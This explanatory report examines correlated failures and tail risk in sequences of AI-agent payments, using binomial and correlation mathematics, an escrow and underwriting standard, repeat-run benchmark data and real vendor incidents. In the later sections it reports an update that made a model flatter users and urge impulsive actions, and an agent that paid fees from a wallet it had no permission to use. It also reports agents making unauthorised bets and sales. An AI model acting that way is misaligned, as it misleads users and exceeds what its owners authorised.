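# Correlated failures and tail risk across sequences of AI-mediated transactions

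## What does it mean to treat AI transactions as independent trials?

Correlated failures are failures that tend to occur together, and tail risk is the chance of losses far larger than usual. Insurers and banks have long studied both. They now matter for AI systems too, because AI agents (programs that use a large language model to take actions as well as produce text) make payments, purchases, trades and other commitments of value for people and firms. A transaction is AI-mediated if an agent decides on it or carries it out. Whoever guarantees such transactions needs to know how many will go wrong on a bad day. The simplest way to estimate this is to treat the transactions as independent trials, which means assuming that each has the same probability of failure regardless of what happens to the others.

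The market is still small in dollar terms. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put agents' purchases through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, at about $20 million over the busiest shopping week of the year. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same days a year earlier, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). But the number of transactions can be large. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on one blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services without a person confirming each payment. More than 87% of them were for ten cents or less. Agents did not make all of these payments, and PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington* describes autonomous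 agents as only a sliver of x402 activity. Still, people trust averages in settings like this, where there are very many small payments.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Andy, who tells an assistant agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars from a named account before a deadline. Andy offers a fee of $0.50 on success, the service agent asks for $2.00, and both sides sign. The service agent must then receive the $10 before anyone can check its work. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a version with $10,000, in which the agent misreads its parameters, places an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything.

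A failure is a transaction whose outcome breaches what the user authorised or agreed to, and so causes a loss. The bet with borrowed money is a failure. If the agent converts the money as told and the Canadian dollar falls the next morning, Andy loses money, but the transaction is not a failure. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, similarly warns, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, of agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority."

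Published figures often use a looser measure of failure. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) describes a test by the card network Visa in which 22 agents made 15 purchases each, and 57% of the purchases ended in a product that suited the user's need. The other 43% is not a failure rate in the sense used here, because an agent can choose a poor television while following its instructions. Contracts can also classify an agent's mistake as an authorised purchase. The retailer Target now treats whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. That rule determines whether Target or the shopper pays, but an insurer that had promised to cover the agent's mistakes would still owe the money.

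### The binomial count

Under the independent-trials model, every transaction fails with the same probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. Two assumptions sit in that sentence, a common rate and independence, and the second does most of the work. Together they fix the whole distribution of the number of failures *K* among *n* transactions. It is the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

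Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* transactions fail. The rest of the formula is the probability that those *k* fail and the others succeed, which is the product of the individual probabilities if the transactions are independent.

Each transaction has an indicator that equals 1 if the transaction fails and 0 otherwise, with mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Means always add, so the expected number of failures in *n* transactions is *np*. If the indicators are uncorrelated, their variances also add, and the variance of the count is *np*(1 − *p*). Correlation changes this variance by adding covariance terms to the sum.

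Suppose a hypothetical firm's agents carry out 10,000 transactions a day with a mean failure rate of 0.1%. For now, suppose also that every failure costs the same and that the firm holds reserves for 50 failures a day. If each transaction is an independent trial with the same probability of failure, the expected count is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failures a day. The variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. On 99.9% of days, the firm will see 21 failures or fewer.

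The reserve of 50 is five times the mean and more than twelve standard deviations above it. The chance of more than 50 failures in a day is 3.3 in 10²⁰ by the exact binomial formula, and 3.6 in 10²⁰ by the Poisson distribution, the usual approximation when *n* is large and *p* is small. Either way, the firm would wait, on average, millions of times the age of the universe for one such day. Nobody could defend a probability to twenty decimal places for a real operational risk, so a reader who sees a figure like this should check the assumptions behind it before considering the size of the reserve.

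Yet the arithmetic is correct, and the result is more reassuring for a larger business. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transactions. A hundred times as many transactions cut the relative variation to a tenth.

| Transactions a day | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean | Failures not exceeded on 99.9% of days |
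|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 316% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32% | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | about 1,100 |

All three rows have the same failure rate. A firm with 100 transactions a day must be ready for twenty times its average, while one with a million needs a margin of only about 10% above its average. This shrinking margin is why insurers pool risks and why a large book of small agent payments looks so safe. Every figure in the last two columns depends on failures being independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts loss independence among the classical tests of whether a risk is insurable. It concludes that the test "fails sharply" for the breakdown of an AI model on which many firms rely, because all of those firms could claim at once.

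### Value at risk, expected shortfall and failure correlation

The standard deviation describes ordinary days. For bad ones, risk managers mostly use two other numbers.

Value at risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed with no more than a stated probability. At a probability of 0.1%, or one day in a thousand, it is the cost of 21 failures for the firm above. It doesn't measure how far losses exceed that amount on the worst days. For example, a different firm might lose nothing on 9,995 days out of 10,000 and $10 million on each of the other five. Its value at risk at the 0.1% level is zero, because its chance of a loss on any day is only 0.05%.

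Expected shortfall fixes this by averaging the losses over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst 0.1% of those 10,000 days is ten days. Five of them cost $10 million each and five cost nothing, so the expected shortfall is $5 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates premiums for agents that use software tools, and adds a charge for the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The name used in the paper is conditional value at risk, another common term for expected shortfall.

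For the firm with 10,000 independent transactions, value at risk is 21 failures and expected shortfall, over the same worst 0.1% of days, is about 22. The two measures are close because, under the binomial distribution, a day that exceeds the threshold rarely exceeds it by much.

Failure correlation puts a number on departures from independence. It is the ordinary correlation between the failure indicators of two transactions. If both fail with probability *p*, and the probability that they fail together is *p*₁₂, then

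failure correlation = (*p*₁₂ − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If the transactions are independent, *p*₁₂ equals *p*², which is one in a million when *p* is 0.1%, and the correlation is zero. When failures are rare, even a correlation that people would probably ignore in survey data or share prices can matter a good deal. For example, if *p* is 0.1% and the failure correlation is 0.01, the failure of one transaction raises the other's chance of failure to about 1.1%, eleven times the original rate.

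### A specimen: the Agentic Risk Standard

Modellers usually assume independence without arguing for it, by drawing random numbers in the first convenient way. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, is a useful example. It is a set of rules for holding and releasing money when an agent does a job. The rules fix in advance who pays if the job goes wrong, without changing how the agent behaves.

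The rules treat the agent's fee and the user's own money separately. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it only once an evaluator has accepted the work. That is enough for a slide deck or a report, because the fee is about all the user can lose. In Andy's currency exchange, the service agent also needs the $10 first, so an underwriter can take on the risk of failure for a premium. In the worked example, the underwriter asks Andy for $0.20 and asks the service agent to lock up $1 as collateral, which the agent forfeits if it causes a covered failure. The underwriter covers the remaining loss up to an agreed limit. If the service agent refuses to post collateral, Andy may still go ahead, but without cover.

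Hua and colleagues simulated a market of 5,000 jobs, each of which puts a user's money at risk. For each job, the program draws an amount at stake and a failure probability. The amount comes from a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. With the paper's settings, the median amount is about $55, and a few very large jobs raise the mean to about $112. The failure probability comes from a Beta(1.5, 8.5) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a mean of 0.15. If the job goes ahead, a separate random draw with that probability decides whether it fails.

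The simulated people follow simple rules. The underwriter estimates the probability of failure and sets collateral that rises steeply with that estimate. The premium is the expected loss left after collateral, multiplied by one plus a loading, which is the margin for capital, costs and profit. The user estimates the expected loss from 100 past outcomes of the same service provider, each drawn independently, with some noise added for imperfect memory, and buys cover if the estimate exceeds the premium. The provider posts collateral with a probability that falls from 90% when the amount demanded is negligible to 10% when it equals the whole amount at stake. If the provider refuses, the user goes ahead uninsured half the time.

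Drawing a new failure probability independently for every job leaves out good and bad conditions that affect many jobs at once. A job picked at random fails with probability 0.15 regardless of what happened to the rest. If all 5,000 went ahead, the number of failures would follow the same binomial distribution as if every job had a failure rate of exactly 0.15, with a mean of 750 and a standard deviation of about 25. This market therefore cannot have a week in which all providers get worse together, or a user whose 100 past outcomes all come from one unusually quiet month.

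Hua and colleagues then raised the loading from 0 to 1.0 for an underwriter that knew each job's failure probability exactly. Adoption, the share of transactions in which the user takes cover, fell from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' average loss was 61% lower with no loading but only 24% lower at a loading of 1.0. Both changes are expected, since fewer users buy cover when it is more expensive, which leaves fewer protected. The underwriter's final wallet followed a less regular pattern. It rose from −1,412 with no loading to 3,419 at a loading of 0.1, peaked at 9,431 at 0.6, and stayed positive but uneven at higher loadings.

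The negative wallet could have arisen by chance, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that an actuarially fair premium, one equal to the expected loss, cannot cover tail losses. With a perfect estimate and no loading, the premium on each covered job equals the failure probability times the amount that collateral leaves uncovered, which is also the expected payout. Expected profit is therefore zero on every job. The user's decision to buy and the provider's decision to post collateral don't change this, because neither party knows how the job will turn out. Total profit also has an expected value of zero, so it will often be negative.

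How far the underwriter's wallet fell below zero is a matter of luck, because the simulation ran from one fixed random seed. With about 2,230 covered jobs and the paper's distributions, the wallet would have a standard deviation of roughly 3,700 without collateral. Collateral reduces that, but hardly enough to make −1,412 surprising, and another seed could just as easily have produced a profit. Hua and colleagues attribute fluctuations in a related result, the share of failures that collateral demands prevent, to simulation noise, and the wallet figure calls for the same caution.

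A standard result about random walks gives a sound reason for a positive loading, meaning a premium set above expected losses. An insurer with limited capital and no expected profit will exhaust any reserve if it trades for long enough. One run of 5,000 jobs could not have established this.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Hua and colleagues let the underwriter make mistakes. At the extreme, it estimates every failure probability as zero and provides cover for free. Adoption climbs to 82% and users' losses fall by as much as 91%, so the cover looks like a success by the measures users would see, but the wallet ends at −67,483. That is close to the expected loss on about 4,100 covered jobs at some $17 each, or roughly $69,000, so luck had very little to do with it. Random good and bad outcomes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of jobs, whereas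 the loss from an error in the rate applied to every job grows in proportion to the number of jobs.

Hua and colleagues call the simulation intentionally minimal and do not try to match its rates to real ones. Its mean failure rate of 15% is far above the 0.1% of the firm with 10,000 transactions. At that lower rate, a user who looked at 100 past outcomes would see no failures nine times out of ten. They see modelling risk as the obstacle to such a standard, since they consider the settlement rules manageable. Under the heading of stress regimes, they ask for benchmarks that capture rare bad outcomes instead of average performance, and for measurements of how failure rates vary with task difficulty, the tools an agent can reach, time pressure and changes in the kind of work it receives. Several of those conditions could change for many agents on the same day.

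Xu and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption. Their theorem on how much history an insurer needs before it can price an agent's work still assumes independent episodes from one unchanging distribution. Their model of contracts, however, includes a small probability that an event such as a faulty model update moves every episode to a different level of loss at once. As a result, the variance of the average loss no longer falls to zero as the insurer adds episodes.

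## Which extreme events does independence understate, and which does it overstate?

Correlation changes how failures cluster, but not their average number. Means add even when transactions depend on each other, so the firm with 10,000 transactions a day still averages 10 failures a day if all 10,000 fail together on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other 999. Dependence therefore doesn't change an insurer's expected loss, but it does change the reserve the insurer has to hold.

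### How correlation enters the variance

Correlation adds a covariance term to the binomial variance for every ordered pair of transactions. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, and each term is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the failure correlation. For the failure count *K*, this gives

Var(*K*) = *np*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If some pairs are more correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs. Correlation multiplies the binomial variance by the term in square brackets. Because *r* is multiplied by *n* − 1, its effect grows with the number of transactions. With 10,000 transactions, a failure correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by about 101, which raises the standard deviation from 3.2 failures to about 32.

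Correlation also limits the benefit of pooling. As the book grows, the standard deviation divided by the mean levels off at √(*r*(1 − *p*)/*p*) instead of shrinking to zero. For a failure rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.01, that limit is 316%, the same relative variation that a firm with only 100 independent transactions a day would have, even if the book holds a million transactions.

The binomial variance is therefore a good approximation only while (*n* − 1)*r* is well below 1. The error stays under 10% for up to about 1,000 transactions if *r* is 0.0001, about 100 if it is 0.001, and 11 if it is 0.01.

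A firm can pass this test and still badly underestimate the tail risk. Suppose that on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, a fault makes 100 extra transactions fail at the firm that handles 10,000 a day. This adds roughly 1 to a variance of 9.99, so (*n* − 1)*r* is only about 0.1. But the chance of more than 50 failures in a day rises from 3.3 in 10²⁰ to about 1 in 10,000.

### One expected failure, three ways

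Uncertainty about the failure rate does not by itself make failures cluster. In a set of 1,000 transactions with one expected failure, for example, some might each have a 1% chance of failing and the rest no chance. The 1% risk could be assigned to transactions in at least three ways.

In the first arrangement, the firm knows which transactions are risky. Exactly 100 of the 1,000 transactions go to a difficult website, where each has a 1% chance of failing, and the other 900 are safe. The variance of the number of failures is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99.

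Alternatively, each transaction might independently have a 10% chance of meeting a difficult website. Before its website is known, each transaction then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. The number of failures is exactly binomial, as in the market that Hua and colleagues simulated, and its variance is 0.999.

Finally, the day might have a 10% chance of being bad, for example because of a faulty model update. Each of the 1,000 transactions then has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is 10 on a bad day, compared with 0 on a good one. Random variation within bad days contributes 0.99 to the variance, as before, and the difference between good and bad days adds 10² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, for a total of 9.99. The failure correlation is 0.009, so the variance formula also gives about 10, from 0.999 × (1 + 999 × 0.009).

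| | Known risky group | Separate draw for each transaction | One draw for the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| Chance of at least 1 failure | 63.4% | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| Chance of at least 3 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Chance of at least 5 | 0.34% | 0.36% | 9.7% |
| Chance of at least 10 | 0.8 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million | 5.4% |

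Only the shared rate produces clusters of failures. It makes a day with ten or more failures about half a million times as likely as under independence, but a day with any failure about one-sixth as likely. Because the average stays at one failure a day, a day with ten failures must be offset by about nine days with none.

The fall from 63% to 10% is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the day's failure rate is *q*, the chance that all 1,000 transactions succeed is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This function of *q* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve lies above the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. Here the chance of a perfect day is 100% at a rate of zero and 0.004% at a rate of 1%, which averages to about 90% over good and bad days. At the average rate of 0.1%, it is only 37%. Whatever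 the possible rates are, an uncertain shared rate makes a perfect day more likely, and "at least one failure" less likely, than a fixed rate with the same average.

The chance of ten or more failures barely rises with the failure rate at first, then climbs steeply. It is 1 in 10 million at a rate of 0.1% and 54% at a rate of 1%. A 10% chance that the rate is 1% therefore gives a 5.4% chance of ten or more failures, far more than the chance at the average rate. In general, the chance of *k* or more failures is convex in the rate up to (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) and concave above it, so the effect changes direction as *k* grows. In this example, the change happens between two failures and three.

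Assuming independence overstates the risk of a catastrophe that takes only one failure and understates the risk of one that takes many failures together. An agent that could leak a firm's private signing key needs to fail only once, so clustering lowers the chance of disaster on a given day. For a firm that holds reserves for nine failures, clustering raises the chance that losses exceed the reserves. In the signing-key case, clustering makes less difference over longer periods. If bad days arrive independently, the chance of at least one failure in 30 days is 96% with the shared rate and nearly 100% without it.

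### General results

The known risky group has slightly less variance than the binomial, and this is true in general. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, compared independent trials with different known probabilities but the same expected total. The variance is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Unequal probabilities reduce it by the sum of their squared distances from the average, which is 0.009 in the example above. Hoeffding also proved that equal probabilities maximise the expected value of any strictly convex function of the count, and that they give the highest chance of exceeding any whole number that is at least the mean and less than the number of trials. An insurer that uses the average rate when it knows its customers' rates differ therefore errs on the side of caution. The proof requires independent trials, so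 the insurer can't rely on it if the rates themselves move together.

The standard results on positive dependence come from reliability engineering. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) studied machines whose components tend to work or fail together. They called a set of variables associated if every pair of non-decreasing functions of them has non-negative covariance. This is stronger than requiring each pair of variables to be positively correlated.

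Let each component's variable be 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The first variable and the product of all the others are both non-decreasing functions, so their covariance cannot be negative. The chance that all components work is therefore at least the chance that the first works times the chance that all the others do. Repeating the step for the remaining components gives

P(all work) ≥ P(1 works) × P(2 works) × … × P(*n* works)

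The same inequality holds with "fail" in place of "work". Huseby and Dahl apply the two results to series and parallel systems in lecture notes for a University of Oslo course. Assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a series system, which needs every part to work, like a trip for which an agent must book the flight, the hotel and the visa appointment correctly. It overestimates the reliability of a parallel system, which needs only one working part, like a payment that goes wrong only if three separate checks all miss the error.

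Association is often easy to establish. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) shows that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated. Independent variables are also associated. Suppose each transaction fails when its own random difficulty plus a common factor, such as the load on a payment system, exceeds some threshold. If the difficulties and the common factor are independent, the failures are associated, and both inequalities apply no matter how strong the common factor is.

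With no information about dependence, only the Fréchet bounds remain, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Transactions cannot all fail more often than the safest of them fails, so the smallest individual probability is an upper limit. The lower limit comes from applying similar reasoning to successes:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

Suppose each of the three payment checks misses 5% of errors. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 1 error in 8,000. But if a firm knows only the three miss rates, the Fréchet bounds allow the joint miss rate to be anywhere from zero to 1 in 20, so by assuming independence the firm could underestimate it by a factor of 400.

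Whatever the dependence between transactions, the probability of at least one failure lies between the largest individual failure probability and the sum of all of them, capped at 1. For 1,000 transactions at 0.1% each, the range is 0.1% to 100%. The average number of failures also limits how often large clusters can occur. If there is one failure per day on average, at most 10% of days can have ten or more, because a higher share would push the average above one. In the bad-day example, the share is 5.4%, more than half of this maximum.

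### Repeated runs of an AI agent

The same distinction between series and parallel systems appears in tests of AI agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the metric pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain no failure. For example, eight successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

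These metrics can distinguish agents that have the same average accuracy. For example, two agents could both average 80% on a set of 100 tasks, and score about 80% on a single run, if one always fails the same 20 tasks and the other has an independent 20% chance of failing each task on every attempt. The first agent's pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%, while the second agent's are 33% and 99.97%.

An insurer could find the 20 impossible tasks and exclude them from cover, whereas random failures can occur in any task. Retrying helps only the agent that fails at random. If 100 customers each repeat a different task every day, the agent with fixed failures produces exactly 20 failures a day, but the same 20 customers suffer all of them.

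Real agents fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten runs per task for each agent configuration. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. The table compares their measurements with those expected from five independent runs at the average success rate.

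| Agent | Success on a single run | All five succeed: measured | All five: if independent | At least one succeeds: measured | At least one: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 13.8% | 0.03% | 27.6% | 65.8% |

In every row, the agents succeed in all five runs far more often than independence predicts, and they also fail in all five far more often. The task's difficulty has the same effect as the bad day, because all five runs share it.

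Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, summarised the effect with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. For pass-or-fail results, this is the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task, so it can be used as *r* in the variance formula. They measured correlations on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, ranging from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

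Sediqin and colleagues calculated a correlation (*r*) of 0.78 between repeats of the same task for Sonnet 4.6, using scores that include partial credit. At that correlation, if a customer's agent repeats one job 30 times, the variance of that customer's failure count is about 24 times the binomial variance. Correlations like this are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the ones that matter for a large portfolio, but they apply only to repeats of one task. Two different tasks on the same day may be barely correlated.

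Newer and more capable agents are still inconsistent. Sediqin and colleagues used public results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, to check whether agents that passed a task on the earliest run passed it on all five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on the earliest run but failed 21 of them at least once in the other runs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 and failed 13 of them at least once.

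Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. A high score means that results are repeatable, whether good or bad. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 because it reliably fails.

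Some agents fail the same task the same way every time. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs. Opus and Qwen each had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce it. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same value for pass^3 and pass@3. This can happen only if, on each task in the class, the model succeeded all three times or failed all three times.

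On another class of tasks in the same benchmark, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents. That result alone is weaker evidence that failures are fixed, because an agent that succeeds at random 10% of the time would also nearly always score zero.

Faulty benchmarks can also produce false consistency. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent is marked as failing every time, however well it does the work. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the tasks they kept, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which are also the closest to what counts as a failure in payments.

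*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers repeat runs, do more of them where mistakes are costly, and set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps the metrics separate instead of merging them into one score, so a high average cannot hide recurring failures.

### When independence is a fair approximation

The case for independence is strongest when errors are idiosyncratic, the portfolio is small and the inputs are stable. There is good evidence for the first condition. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of the text they produce. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens (words or word fragments), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one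 fixed the bug. This happened even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero, because details of the computation, such as rounding, still vary. Variations this small are unlikely to affect many transactions in the same way.

Devstral-2's overall score also varied less from run to run than the binomial predicts. Its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, but would have been 2.2 if all 500 tasks were independent and had the same 63.5% success rate. Hoeffding's result accounts for the difference, because the tasks are a fixed set and some are much harder than others. These runs show no sign of good and bad days that affect all tasks together, although ten runs can reveal only large effects.

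Correlation adds less variance to a small portfolio because the variance formula multiplies *r* by *n* − 1. If a household's agent makes 20 purchases a month and the failure correlation is 0.001, the variance is only about 2% higher than under independence.

Stable inputs are the hardest condition to guarantee. A benchmark holds the model, tools and tasks fixed, so it can support independence only while they stay fixed. In live use, all of them can change for every customer overnight. Even benchmark conditions may drift. Sediqin and colleagues retested Sonnet 4.6 on 50 of the 87 tasks with the same configuration, and results were unstable on 23 of them, compared with about 13 implied by the original campaign. They treat the gap as a reminder that five runs are only a sample. But the gap is more than three standard deviations by a rough binomial calculation, so some shared condition may have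 changed between the campaigns. The way they selected the 50 tasks could also explain part of the gap.

Dependence can also be negative, and independence then overstates the chance of clusters. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) gave a general definition of negative association in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* and showed that it covers sampling without replacement. If a batch of invoices contains exactly five forgeries, the next invoice is less likely to be forged after an agent pays a forged one. Under negative association, the chance that all transactions fail and the chance that none fail are both no higher than under independence.

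An operator who pauses after a failure creates the same pattern. Suppose a firm plans 1,000 transactions at a failure rate of 0.1% and stops for the day at the first failure. The chance of at least one failure stays at 63%, but a second failure becomes impossible, and the expected number of failures falls from 1 to 0.63. Independent transactions with the same expected number of failures would have a 47% chance of at least one failure and a 13% chance of two or more.

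Pausing works only if someone notices the failure before the next transactions go through, and an agent can complete hundreds of payments before anyone reads an alert. There is also a limit to how much negative dependence can help. The variance of the number of failures cannot be negative, so the average failure correlation among 1,000 transactions cannot fall below −1/999, or about −0.001. It can rise as high as 1, which would multiply the binomial variance by 1,000.

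## Do failures of AI systems occur together in practice?

Failures of AI systems do occur together, for at least two reasons. A company can change or break a model for many customers at once, and separate models can make the same mistakes on the same task. AI companies have published accounts of faulty servers and updates, and researchers have measured shared mistakes in experiments. There is much less evidence from records of real payments made by AI agents.

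### Faults that reached many users

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of poor answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs in the systems that run the models were the cause. The earliest appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

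Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

A misrouted request does not necessarily fail, and Anthropic did not publish a count of wrong outcomes. The effect on the firm with 10,000 transactions a day would depend on how much worse the wrong servers performed. Suppose the firm's failure rate is normally 0.1% but rises to 1% on a wrong server. If 16% of its requests were misrouted for a whole day, it would expect 24 failures instead of 10. Under the independent-trials model, more than 21 failures should occur on only one day in a thousand, but on this day the chance would be about 70%. A reserve for 50 failures would still almost certainly be enough. But if the failure rate on a wrong server were 10%, the firm would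 expect 168 failures, more than three times its reserve.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered one request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some were affected much more severely. An agent making a series of payments would have tended to stay on the wrong server, so its failures would have clustered in one customer's account as well as on particular days.

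Customers who used the same models through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither service. A list of the models each customer used would therefore not have predicted which customers were affected, because the faults were in the servers and software that ran the models.

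Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared, and finished extending the fix to every platform two weeks later. Its usual tests had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which the company says looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Someone who saw only the complaints could easily have concluded that the failures were independent.

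OpenAI had a shorter but broader incident in April 2025, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

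OpenAI does not mention any purchases or financial losses. But a shopping agent with the same fault might approve purchases it should have questioned, and it would do so for all its users in the same few days.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. The trial may have shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also trained the updated model on those ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in the trial.

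### Payment errors by single agents

Reported cases of AI agents making unauthorised or mistaken payments and sales in 2026 mostly involve one agent at a time. In February, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a social media user 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended, worth about $250,000 (Sikder, 2026, *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*). In June, an OpenAI research model ran out of funds during a coding task and paid its transaction fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that the tokens were for testing and had no real value. OpenAI discovered the payment three months later, when it reviewed older models' activity.

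A third case may have a cause that other users share. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a man whose agent, Meta's Muse, accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said it would make the permission prompt clearer. Anyone who saw the same prompt could have misread it the same way, but we can't tell from one case how many people did.

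### Different models, same wrong answers

A faulty update affects one company's customers, but if models from several companies learned similar things from similar data, their shared mistakes can affect customers of all those companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often, on average, than they would have by chance. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the AI company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 60% of the questions both missed, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was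 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair on Helm, from Google and the software company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not failure correlations, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could fail independently of each other and still give the same wrong answer on 60% of the few questions they both missed.

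Agreement on wrong answers matters when a firm uses one model to check another. Suppose two models read every invoice, and the firm pays only if they report the same amount. If both misread an invoice, the firm notices only if their amounts differ. At 60% agreement, the firm would miss 60% of these double errors, compared with 33% if the models picked their wrong answers at random.

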